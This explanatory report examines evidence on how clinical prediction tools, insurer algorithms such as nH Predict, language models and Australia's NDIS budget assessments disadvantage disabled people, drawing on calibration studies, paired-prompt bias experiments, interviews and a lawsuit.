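Disabled people who say a model disadvantages them will usually need figures to prove it. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic, including disability. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

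## Evidence on health-care prediction tools

Outsiders rarely learn whether a benefit agency's model was right about the people it picked out. Clinical tools are somewhat easier to check, because a patient's later records usually show what happened. A few researchers have now compared predictions with outcomes separately for patients with and without a disability. In the clearest recent case, a tool predicted that within a year about 28 people in a group with learning disabilities would go to hospital after a fall, but 163 did.

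### How a clinical tool can fail disabled patients

A clinical prediction tool estimates the chance of an event such as a heart attack, usually from a formula fitted to data from past patients, few of whom may have been disabled. *Navigating a new era in cardiovascular disease epidemiology* (Emeto, 2026) cites an analysis of trial rules that found widespread disability-related exclusions, many with no scientific or ethical justification. Cancer trials include too many patients with a good "performance status", a rating of how well someone manages ordinary activities, according to *Bias and Class Imbalance in Oncologic Data* (Tasci, Zhuge and colleagues, 2022). Analysts also often leave disability out of AI models because it is hard to record consistently. A tool based on data from fitter patients can still work for disabled people if the same factors raise their risk by the same amount, but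 only testing can show whether they do.

Another cause is diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician blames a new symptom on a patient's existing disability. Owen, an invented example, is 52, has a learning disability and speaks very little. He stops climbing stairs and starts sleeping in a chair. His doctor attributes these changes to his disability, but Owen has heart failure. His record shows no heart disease, so a model fitted to records like his will underestimate how common heart disease is in people with learning disabilities. Checking the model against the same records will not reveal the error, because the missed diagnoses are absent from them.

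A blood pressure reading that is normal for one person can be a warning sign for another. An injury high in the spinal cord often lowers resting blood pressure. If a patient's usual upper reading is 95, a tool designed for the general population may keep raising false alarms. The same tool would classify a reading of 130 as healthy, although for him it could be the start of a dangerous surge. The tool would need his usual reading to avoid both errors.

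Finally, a tool may predict the care that people received when the hospital wants to know what care they need.

### Cost as a measure of illness

The best-known demonstration of this last problem concerns race, and it did not measure disability. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The tool predicted each patient's future health-care costs. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, using scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

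The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

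The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. Black patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent of those selected.

Emeto applies this finding to disabled people "by direct analogy". He argues that if a model used all hospital admissions, or spending on other conditions, as a proxy for heart risk, it would rank disabled people too low, because they mostly use services related to their disability. He did not test this, and a model trained to predict total cost could overstate the heart risk of some disabled people and understate that of others. Someone whose spinal injury costs $40,000 a year to treat would rank high even if her heart were healthy, while Owen, whose doctor rarely examines him, would rank low.

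Later work has mostly repeated the original finding or applied it to other groups. *Examining inclusivity* (Marko, Neagu and Anand, 2025) reviews 129 articles on AI and marginalised groups, including disabled people, and explains the cost problem in terms of Black patients. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (2026) uses Dutch health records to study people with a migration background and raises a similar doubt about hospital admission as a prediction target. The records did not show who had access to care, so admissions may not have reflected need.

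Direct tests of this mechanism for disabled patients are hard to find. Researchers could test it by having clinicians examine disabled and non-disabled people with the same predicted cost, then comparing how much untreated illness the clinicians find in each group.

### Predicting falls among people with learning disabilities

In *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026) directly tested the accuracy of eFalls, a fall-prediction tool for people aged 65 and over, on the records of 32,410 people aged 18 to 65. All were under the care of one National Health Service trust in northern England that provides mental health and learning disability services. In the UK, "learning disability" means a lifelong difficulty with learning and coping independently, which most other countries call intellectual disability.

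The tool uses 75 facts about a person, such as age, number of medicines and past diagnoses, to estimate the probability that they will go to hospital with a fall or fracture in the next 12 months. Having a learning disability is not one of them. The table compares the tool's predictions with what happened. The predicted numbers are calculated from the ratios Chen and colleagues report.

| | With a learning disability | Without |
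|---|---|---|
| People | 1,771 | 30,639 |
| Went to hospital after a fall or fracture | 163 | 506 |
| Number the tool predicted | about 28 | about 389 |
| Actual number ÷ predicted number | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| C-statistic | 0.707 | 0.795 |

The C-statistic measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who fell a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The tool therefore ranked people with learning disabilities less well, but its larger failure was underestimating their risk. It gave them an average risk of 1.6 per cent, barely above the 1.3 per cent it gave everyone else, when their actual rate was 9.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues consider prevention worth offering at a risk somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent. A service that relied on the tool would have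 offered prevention to few people with learning disabilities, although their actual average risk was close to that range.

A common remedy is recalibration, which adjusts all the predictions so that their total matches the actual total. Multiplying every risk by 1.6 would roughly do this. The tool would then predict about 45 hospital visits among people with learning disabilities, far below the actual 163, and about 623 among everyone else, which is too many. Chen and colleagues fitted a slightly more flexible adjustment to the whole cohort and report that it made the predictions match exactly in every subgroup. A single adjustment of that kind cannot do this when the original errors differ so much between groups, so those subgroup figures are unreliable. Chen and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion, which is that recalibration may not be enough and the tool may need predictors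 specific to learning disability.

Age does not fully explain the gap, because nearly everyone in the study, with or without a learning disability, was too young for the tool. The gap may also arise because people with learning disabilities under a specialist trust's care have greater needs than other people with learning disabilities. The study also counted hospital visits, and support staff may send someone to hospital after a fall that a person living alone would ignore. However, overshadowing probably distorts this outcome less than most, because a broken bone is harder to blame on an existing disability than breathlessness is.

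The result applies to one trust and to a use the tool was not designed for. It does not show how well eFalls works for people over 65 with learning disabilities. NICE, England's health guideline body, advises against routinely using stand-alone tools to predict falls in older people. Chen and colleagues suggest using eFalls only to help decide whom clinicians should review first, but this would still depend on the scores that were so low for people with learning disabilities.

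### Heart disease scores that leave out learning disability

Doctors use heart risk scores to decide who should be offered preventive treatment, such as statins. Three of the most widely used scores, QRISK3 in the UK, SCORE2 in Europe and ASCVD in the US, do not include learning disability or Down syndrome. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, built a new score, QR4, from the records of 9.98 million adults in England. They found that, after accounting for other risk factors, women with Down syndrome developed heart disease or stroke at 3.18 times the rate of other women, and men at 2.35 times the rate of other men. For other learning disabilities, the figures were 1.45 for women and 1.17 for men.

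Hippisley-Cox and colleagues then compared QR4 with QRISK3 in 3.2 million other people in England. QR4 moved 3,554 of them, about 0.1 per cent, above the 10 per cent risk at which UK guidelines class someone as high risk. These included 72 people with Down syndrome, nearly 5 per cent of everyone with the condition in the data, and 57 people with other learning disabilities, about 0.5 per cent of that group.

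The new score hardly changed overall accuracy, raising the C-statistic from 0.831 to 0.835 among women in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An evaluator who looked only at that figure would see little reason to add Down syndrome to a score, because a large improvement for a very small group barely affects the average. Florida's method for choosing budget variables could leave out rare needs for a similar reason.

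The study is strong evidence that the older scores omit a real risk, but weaker evidence about how accurate any score is for disabled people, because it breaks down accuracy by ethnicity and nation but not by disability. Its data from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could hardly have supported a breakdown by disability, since only 335 of 3.5 million people there had a recorded learning disability other than Down syndrome, compared with 10,962 of 3.2 million in England. The two groups had similar numbers of people with Down syndrome, at 1,882 and 1,507, so the difference almost certainly comes from how clinics record learning disability.

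When Ho, Rohra and colleagues (2021) used the QRISK3 cardiovascular risk score with 143 patients at one clinic, they knew of no published study of the score in people with intellectual disability (*Cardiovascular risk quantification using QRISK-3 score in people with intellectual disability*).

### Models without a fair comparison

Some studies report a model's accuracy for disabled patients but do not show whether it works less well for them than for other patients. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* (Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues, 2025) describes a random forest built from 62,243 hospital admissions of 9,618 people with learning disabilities in Wales. The model used information from the first 24 hours to predict whether a stay would last at least four days. Its C-statistic was about 0.76 for both sexes, and it missed about 22 to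 23 per cent of long stays.

The researchers tested whether the model was fair across ethnic groups, although about a quarter of the patients had no recorded ethnicity. Everyone in the study had a learning disability, so the study could not measure any gap between them and other patients. But it shows that developers can build a reasonably accurate model for people whom general tools often overlook.

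Length of stay is also a problematic prediction target because it doesn't always reflect how long a patient needs hospital care. Abakasanga and colleagues cite research that found about 2,000 people with learning disabilities or autism in long-stay hospitals in the UK at any one time, 350 of whom had been there for more than a decade. The research attributed the long stays to the patients' own characteristics or to the limits of the system supporting them. Those hospitals differ from the ones in the Welsh study, but in both, a patient can be well enough to leave and have nowhere suitable to go. A model trained on her record then learns to predict long stays for similar patients, even if they don't need them.

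*Race/ethnicity, disability, and antenatal depression in the United States* (2026) compares separate random forest models of depression in pregnancy for Black and white women with and without disabilities, using 2019 survey data from 23 US states and other jurisdictions. Its results are easy to misread. The models for disabled women ranked risk better than those for other women but had worse (higher) Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

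A worse Brier score may only mean that depression is more common in a group. Suppose 10 per cent of women in one group and 30 per cent in another have depression, and a model assigns each woman her group's rate as her predicted risk. The Brier scores are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, although the model is equally well calibrated for both groups. The more informative calibration plots show that, among disabled women at very high risk, the models underestimated the risk for Black women and overestimated it for white women. Combining the results for all disabled women could have hidden both errors.

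### How rarely researchers publish results by disability

There seems to be no reliable count of how many clinical tools have published accuracy figures for disabled patients, but related counts suggest the share is small. *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications* (Kaboré, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 93 studies of health AI and disability. About 60 per cent mentioned equity, but only 12 took a concrete step such as making the sample more diverse, and only six actively involved disabled people. These were studies about disability, so research on general clinical tools probably does worse.

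Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, developers should address fairness. But adherence to such guidelines has historically been very poor, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025). Emeto writes that heart researchers rarely report fairness results by disability. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026) notes that heart surgery models seldom come with calibration results for any patient subgroup. The review also points out that overestimating risk, the opposite of the falls tool's error, can do harm. If a model overestimates a group's risk of dying in surgery, surgeons may refuse operations that would have helped.

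Much of the published concern is therefore inferred from known gaps in the data. The inference is reasonable, but it cannot show the size of a particular tool's error, or even whether the tool overestimates or underestimates risk. The falls study measured a gap for one disability in one place. There is far less evidence for people with physical or sensory disabilities.

### nH Predict and rehabilitation care

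A court case over rehabilitation coverage has drawn more attention than any of these studies. It concerns Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of ordinary Medicare. The plans pay for a limited period of rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay, and someone must decide when that period ends.

UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, owns naviHealth, which built the tool nH Predict. The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that the tool matches patients on details such as age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function.

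This method could fail disabled patients even if it is accurate for most people. For example, a man who already used a wheelchair when he broke his arm may need much longer in rehabilitation than other men of his age with the same fracture, because he needs both arms to move between his bed and his chair. If the database has few people like him, or groups him with people who could walk, the estimate will be too short. The stays in the database may also have ended when an insurer stopped paying, in which case the tool's estimates would reflect past refusals rather than how much care people needed.

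The families of two patients who had died filed the lawsuit in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One of them, Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until his death. The plaintiffs allege that the company used a flawed tool to override doctors, knowing that few patients would appeal. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

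UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The company said its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Internal documents make that reply less convincing. Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, writes that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the tool's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each stay, staff could depart from a 20-day estimate by only about five hours. If it applied to an employee's average across all patients, she could allow some people longer stays only by shortening others. Either way, an estimate that staff must match is more than a guide. The target would also make the tool look accurate, because staff would fit stays to its estimates,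 just as the cut to Ruth's hours made her state's formula look accurate.

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had obtained further records, reported that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during those years, which suggests that automation may have contributed to the rise. However, the figures are not enough to separate the effect of nH Predict from that of other changes, or to determine how many refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth said the report misrepresented its practices.

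In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. He allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the company broke its contract with patients and its duty to deal with them in good faith. He also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's long appeals process. The company has since had to hand over internal information. When Potter described the case on 29 September 2026, no court had decided whether the tool caused wrongful refusals. The remaining claims are not about discrimination, so a win for the plaintiffs might not show whether disabled patients fared worse than others.

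Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Since January 2024, Medicare rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and officials have said that a plan cannot end care based only on an algorithm's estimate of length of stay.

### Why 90 per cent of appeals is not 90 per cent of patients

The 90 per cent error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint. The plaintiffs say that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

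Suppose the company refused 100,000 patients. By the plaintiffs' figures, 200 of them would have appealed and 180 would have won. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 refusals. The company's error rate would be 0.18 per cent if all of those were correct and 99.98 per cent if none were. The appeals alone cannot show where the true rate lies between those limits.

People who appeal are likely to differ from those who do not. A family is more likely to appeal when the patient plainly cannot go home and a doctor will say so. For the true error rate to be 30 per cent, patients with a wrong refusal would need to have been about 21 times as likely to appeal as patients with a correct one, which is a large difference but a possible one. Illness and disability could instead make wrongly refused patients less likely to appeal, because people with nobody to help them may be unable to, as in Idaho.

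As with Social Security appeals, a reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong. An insurer may give in because it is cheaper. Judging the tool would also require comparing the number of days it estimated with the number the patient needed.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans narrow the range a little. In 2023 the plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve care. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. If each win corrected a mistake, at least 9.6 per cent of all refusals, or about 307,000, were wrong. These figures cover all types of care and all ways of making the decision, so they do not measure how well nH Predict performs. The documents UnitedHealth has handed over might show that, if they include the files of patients who did not appeal.

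### The US rule on clinical decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars federally funded health programmes from discriminating on grounds including disability. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI models used to support clinical decisions. The rule could cover both a hospital's risk score and an insurer's tool for judging how much care a patient needs.

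The rule bans discrimination through the use of such tools. Since 1 May 2025, it has also required organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use information on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and on what the developer has told it.

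The duty to look for risky tools depends on which variables a tool uses, so it is poorly suited to the problem of missing information. The English falls tool had no variable for learning disability, which may be one reason it failed. A US hospital would still have to examine a similar tool because it uses age and sex, but staff checking those variables for bias could easily miss the error for people with learning disabilities. The general ban would still apply, but a patient would have to discover the error before she could complain.

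In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but not those for disability, so the duty survived. The department's civil rights office can investigate complaints and seek corrective action, but there is no well-known case of it penalising a hospital or insurer over a tool's treatment of disabled patients. Such a case would need figures for the tool's accuracy broken down by disability, which most US hospitals could not produce because they do not routinely record who is disabled.

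## Experiments and interviews: how disabled people are described and judged

Researchers can test how a language model responds to disability without records of who is disabled, by giving it two copies of a file that differ only in whether they mention a disability. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the mention. This test covers only what the researchers thought to vary. Interviews can reveal problems they would not have thought of, such as a question that makes no sense to the person answering it.

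### Changing one phrase in a patient's file

Owen's doctor blamed the signs of heart failure on his learning disability. To find out whether a model makes the same mistake, a researcher could describe a 52-year-old man who has stopped climbing stairs and sleeps in a chair, and ask the model to rate from 0 to 10 how urgently he needs a heart examination. She would then add that he has a learning disability and ask again. Repeating this with n different cases gives the average effect of the mention:

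average effect = sum of (rating with the disability − rating without it) ÷ n

If the average rating falls from 8 to 6, the effect is −2. Comparing real patients could not isolate the effect as cleanly, because patients with and without learning disabilities also differ in age, symptoms and past care.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which complicates the test. Suppose a model changes its advice in 12 per cent of cases when the researcher asks again. If adding a disability changes the advice in 15 per cent of cases, most of those changes are probably due to chance. The researcher therefore has to run each version several times or control the randomness.

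*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a careful design of this kind, though it does not test disability. The researchers gave models eight versions of each case, covering four races and two sexes, with all other wording identical. They compared each version with the one about a white man, using the same random seed (the number that controls a model's random choices). The larger of their two studies used six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, with 24 model configurations. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name that suggested them.

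A disability is harder to add than a name because "uses a wheelchair" makes the file longer and gives the model functional information as well as an identity. The researcher can check for the effect of length with a third version containing an irrelevant detail, such as "has a brother in Leeds". If that detail changes the answers as much as the wheelchair does, the model may only be reacting to the extra words.

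The same method could test incomplete information directly. A researcher could delete the line in Ruth's file about needing help to get out of bed, then check whether the model's summary lists this need as unknown or describes her as independent. The pain study similarly included the patient's own pain rating in its pilot cases but left it out of its main cases, where the models could therefore rely more on race and sex.

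### From toxicity scores to care records

In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020), Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues tested software that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, which websites use to filter abusive comments. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, so an extra word was not enough to raise the score. "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, and "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62. Phrases about disability also lowered the scores from a sentiment model, which rates text as positive or negative.

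The training data may explain part of this. Comments that mentioned mental illness were often also about gun violence, homelessness or drug addiction, so a model could learn to treat mentions of the illness as a sign of toxic text. Wang and colleagues note that moderation software with this fault can censor disabled people for mentioning their own disabilities.

*AccessEval* (2025) compares the answers of 21 current language models to pairs of questions, one neutral and one mentioning a disability, across six subject areas and nine types of disability. Answers to questions that mentioned a disability tended to have more factual errors, a more negative tone and more stereotypes. The effects were largest for hearing, speech and mobility disabilities. The factual errors are probably the clearest evidence of harm, because a negative tone may be appropriate in some answers, such as one about a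 building that somebody cannot enter.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used records closer to a benefits file, although it varied gender, not disability. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each, and had models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by gender. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Summarising two versions of the same record, it described the man as having poor mobility and no care package, and the woman as independent and able to manage her personal care.

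A social worker who read only those summaries might well offer the man more help. However, Rickman did not measure care decisions, so the study shows a representational harm, but the allocational harm is only an inference. The results for Llama 3 also show that the fault is avoidable and that an agency needs to test the model it plans to use.

*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tests how stigmatising language in clinical notes affects AI models' treatment decisions. The researchers added up to seven stigmatising sentences to each note. One sentence made the decisions significantly worse, and they worsened further with each increase in the number of sentences. Sentences that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms worsened decisions more than those that blamed or insulted the patient. Qwen's and DeepSeek's decisions changed most, and GLM's changed least.

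The researchers suggest that doubt leaves a model with fewer objective facts, which could be a particular problem for disabled people whose symptoms do not show up on a scan. A nurse who writes that Ruth "claims" she cannot get out of bed records the same need as one who writes that she cannot, but a model might give it less weight. The experiment shows that a worse description can cause a worse recommendation. It did not single out disability, so it does not show how often this happens to disabled patients, and a clinician might overrule the model.

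### When the answers should differ

Some differences between paired answers are justified, because disability can be relevant to treatment and support. A model that gave everyone the same exercise plan after an operation could injure someone with severe arthritis. The table gives four invented questions about a woman that a researcher could ask with and without the phrase "uses a wheelchair".

| Question to the model | Should the wheelchair change the answer? |
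|---|---|
| Which clinic should she go to? | Yes, because she needs step-free access |
| How many hours of help does she need at home? | Possibly, depending on what she can do in her own home |
| Does her chest pain need urgent attention? | It should not make the model less cautious |
| Would she want doctors to resuscitate her? | No, because the wheelchair says nothing about her wishes |

Experts can judge whether a difference between paired answers is justified. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), experts graded GPT-4o's answers to 84 pairs of questions about care for people with serious illness. The questions in each pair differed in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. The experts judged that 91 per cent of the paired answers should not differ, and found bias at a rate of 26 per cent.

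Out of 100 such pairs, about 91 should have matching answers and nine should not. A study that counted every difference as bias would wrongly include those nine. A model that ignored the patient's identity would give matching answers for every pair and get those nine wrong, but a score based only on matching answers would count them as correct.

The graders found bias at significantly different rates, so they did not apply the same standard. They were also palliative care experts, and a disabled patient might disagree with them about which differences are acceptable. A study could reduce this problem by having clinicians and disabled people decide separately what each answer should contain before either group sees the model's output. It could then report the pairs on which the two groups disagreed.

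With some benefits files, researchers can check a model's answer against a rule instead of judging whether it seems reasonable. Under Missouri's points rule, for example, two applicants with the same answers to the scored questions should get the same total, whatever diagnoses appear elsewhere in their files. If a model applying the rule gives them different totals, at least one total is wrong.

Matching answers can also both be wrong. If Ruth's file does not mention that she needs help in the morning, a model may recommend 18 hours whether or not the file includes her arthritis diagnosis. The paired difference would be zero, although she needs 28 hours. Paired tests therefore need some cases for which the researchers know the right answer.

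### What disabled people notice

In *"I Wouldn't Say Offensive But..."*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) had 56 disabled people question a chatbot in 19 focus groups and comment on its replies. Participants seldom called a reply openly offensive, but they objected to stories in which disabled characters were helpless or had superhuman abilities, and to happy endings in which the disability disappeared. Wang and colleagues quote one exchange in which the chatbot said a character could not play basketball because he was in a wheelchair.

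A toxicity filter would probably not flag that explanation, because it is politely worded. But it misstates what a person can do, and a similar mistake could matter a great deal in a benefits assessment. A disabled reader may notice the error at once from experience, while someone who has never seen wheelchair basketball may find the explanation plausible.

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) compared how people and software judge social media comments aimed at disabled people. Toxicity filters and language models scored 200 comments, then 190 participants rated the same comments and assessed the language models' explanations. The software rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did, and its scores for prejudice against disabled people were inconsistent. Participants found the explanations lacked nuance, made wrong assumptions and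 sounded judgemental.

Hutchinson and colleagues found the reverse, that harmless sentences scored too high. The two studies tested different software five years apart, but if one filter had both faults, its developers could not correct them by moving the cut-off. Lowering it would catch more abuse but also remove more comments like "I am a blind person", and raising it would do the opposite. The developers would have to change how the filter scores text.

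Neither study tested care notes or benefits files. Wang and colleagues mention research on software that transcribes medical appointments, which found that patients may speak less freely because they fear that someone will misinterpret the transcript and refuse them disability benefits. A doctor they trust can decide what to leave out of the notes. If patients hold back when the software is running, a tool that captures every word could produce a less complete record. However, the research concerns patients' fears and does not show that anyone lost benefits because of a transcript.

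### A count of 175 harms

Wang and colleagues' review is the broadest collection of such findings. They searched mainly one database of computing research, found 423 publications and kept 76. They identified 175 instances of harm in these publications and grouped those instances into 48 themes.

Only about 10 per cent of the instances (17 or 18) were allocational harms, while more than a third (61) were interpersonal, such as loss of privacy or control. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding from these counts that software rarely takes resources away from disabled people. They chose journals and conferences that focus on people's experience of using technology, and about a third of the papers concerned blind or partially sighted people. Many of the harms involve tools that disabled people use themselves, such as apps that describe photographs. People can often tell when an app fails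 to recognise them, but they may never see the formula that reduced their care hours.

The counts also depend on the reviewers' interpretation. The papers rarely named the type of harm they described, so Wang and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, which they called "an imperfect process" in their 2024 draft. One author labelled the harms, and the team deliberately did not seek agreement on the labels. They sometimes counted one event as two harms, as when they recorded a chatbot's fixation on visible disabilities as one instance of stereotyping and one of erasure. Some of the other instances were possible harms that researchers had predicted.

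The review covers papers from 2019 to 2023, so it includes little about the language models that agencies and clinics might use now. It is most useful as a list of harms to look for. Someone testing a benefits tool could check it against the 48 themes, but the number of papers on a theme does not reliably indicate how common or serious the harm is.

### Four hundred profiles for half a million people

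The best interview evidence about automated benefits assessments comes from a plan that Australia abandoned. In 2021 the agency that runs the NDIS, the country's disability support scheme, wanted to replace reports from applicants' own doctors with assessments by contractors. Under the plan, which Van Toorn and Scully (2023) describe in *Unveiling algorithmic power*, an assessor would go through standard questionnaires with the applicant, and software would turn the answers into scores. The software would then use the scores, along with the applicant's age and type of disability, to assign the applicant one of 400 profiles, which would help determine whether the applicant qualified and for how much money.

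The scheme had almost 500,000 participants, so the average profile would have covered about 1,250 people. One of the questionnaires, from the World Health Organization, adds up scores for difficulties in six areas of life, including mobility and self-care. The total can be misleading when disabilities affect each other. Suppose being deaf adds 10 points and being blind adds another 10. A deaf person may rely on sight to follow sign language, and a blind person may rely on hearing to cross a road. Someone who is both deaf and blind may be able to do neither, and could need far more help than 20 points suggests. A disability advocate told van Toorn and Scully that even two people who are both deaf and blind can have quite different needs.

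Van Toorn and Scully interviewed eight people in 2022. Five represented disability organisations, two were current or former officials of the agency, and one had worked in both roles. They also studied evidence from a parliamentary inquiry, which received 376 submissions and held eight public hearings. About 4,270 people had volunteered for trials of the assessments. Van Toorn and Scully did not interview a sample of them, but some advocates described their members' experiences. One said blind members had found the methods too crude to reflect how blindness affected them.

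A witness from outback Western Australia gave the inquiry two examples of questions that did not fit people's lives. One asked whether the person washed fruit, but families there picked fruit from their gardens or gathered it in the bush. Another asked whether a child took his shoes off when he came inside, but most children under 12 did not wear shoes. A parent could not answer accurately, and a low score would not reflect the child's abilities. A paired test that only added or removed a diagnosis would miss this problem, because both versions of the file would contain the same misleading answer.

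The government argued that doctors tended to exaggerate their patients' disabilities and that funding varied too much between regions. An agency official told van Toorn and Scully that the new method would have been simpler and more objective. Bruce Bonyhady, the agency's first chair, replied at the inquiry that people would still have to decide which questions to ask and how to weight the answers. He was right, but standard questions do apply the same judgements to everyone. This is fairer when the questions suit everyone, but otherwise it repeats the same mistake across assessments.

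The government dropped the plan after a campaign led by disabled people, so the 400 profiles never set budgets across the scheme, and most of the harms described in the interviews are predictions. These predictions are informed, because the organisations had heard from people in the trials, but they cannot show how many people would have received too little.

Bonyhady called the plan "roboplanning", after Robodebt, an Australian system that averaged people's income over time and wrongly demanded that they repay benefits. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and was too ill to work for the other half, when she claimed benefits. Averaged over the year, her income would appear to be $1,000 every fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden $1,000 in each fortnight she was ill, although she had earned nothing. Robodebt affected welfare recipients generally, but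 this error would be especially likely for people whose illness comes and goes.

People already in the NDIS have also described being reduced to a profile. UNSW's *Automating NDIS support planning can dehumanise and harm people living with disability* introduces a film, *I Am Not A Number*, about seven people's experiences of the scheme. Van Toorn says in the UNSW piece that profiling leaves out important parts of people's lives. The seven people were chosen for the film, so their accounts can illustrate this experience but can't show how common it is.

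### Computed budgets from April 2027

The NDIS is preparing to change how it calculates budgets. The Australian Department of Health's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, says that adults will start moving to the new system in April 2027 and that all participants should be in it by December 2030. An assessor will go through a modified version of I-CAN, the assessment of 12 areas of life that the agency chose in 2025, and ask about the participant's home, equipment and unpaid help. If necessary, the assessor will also complete some of 23 more detailed assessments, for example on epilepsy or home modifications.

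A set of rules will convert this information into money for 18 categories of support. Some amounts will come from quotes and others from fixed funding levels. For help at home, the calculation starts from the estimated hours of support and their cost:

yearly funding = hours per week × 52 × price per hour

The rules will also adjust some amounts for people in remote areas. Suppose an hour of help costs $70 and an assessor overlooks the two hours that someone like Ruth needs every morning. The mistake removes 14 hours of help a week, or $50,960 a year, from the budget. If the assessor instead records that a sister provides those hours without pay, the budget may depend on how the rules treat unpaid help and on whether anyone asks how long the sister can continue.

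The process has some safeguards against such errors. The assessor will go over the information with the participant at the end of the conversation, and the participant will receive a copy of the report. An official must then review the report and can arrange a replacement assessment. The questions about surroundings and unpaid help also partly address the criticisms of the 2021 plan.

Under the existing system, officials can amend a draft plan produced by software. Under the new system, according to the staff briefing reported by Lyons, the official cannot change the budget and can only accept the assessment or ask for another. A second assessment should help if the first assessor recorded a wrong answer. But if the questionnaire doesn't ask about a need, or the rules allow too little money for it, an accurate second assessment will produce the same inadequate budget.

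Appeals could have the same limitation. A manager told staff that the tribunal would no longer be able to alter a plan, but could order another assessment. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency's decisions, and the decision changed in 73 per cent of them. As with other appeals, these figures can't be used to calculate an error rate for all decisions, but they suggest that many people currently depend on the tribunal to get a different result.

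Another manager said at the briefing that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence. A staff member worried that needs missing from the assessment would then lead to "shortfalls". Disability organisations made a similar objection about participants' written evidence in People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*. The August paper is somewhat more reassuring, because assessors will check for professional reports before most of the detailed assessments. However, it does not describe a similar check for the core assessment, which covers everyday needs such as dressing and moving about.

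The agency told Lyons that the change would reduce human error and save people the time and cost of collecting medical evidence. These are real advantages, especially for people who cannot afford reports.

### Whether the assessment has passed the right test

The government and its critics disagree about whether researchers have tested the assessment properly. The consultation paper describes the method as reliable and independently validated. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) reports that a submission to the Senate questioned the assessment's scientific basis, and writes that the tool has been neither properly validated nor independently reviewed. The autism organisation Amaze (2026) objected in March that nobody had tested the tool for validity or accessibility with autistic people.

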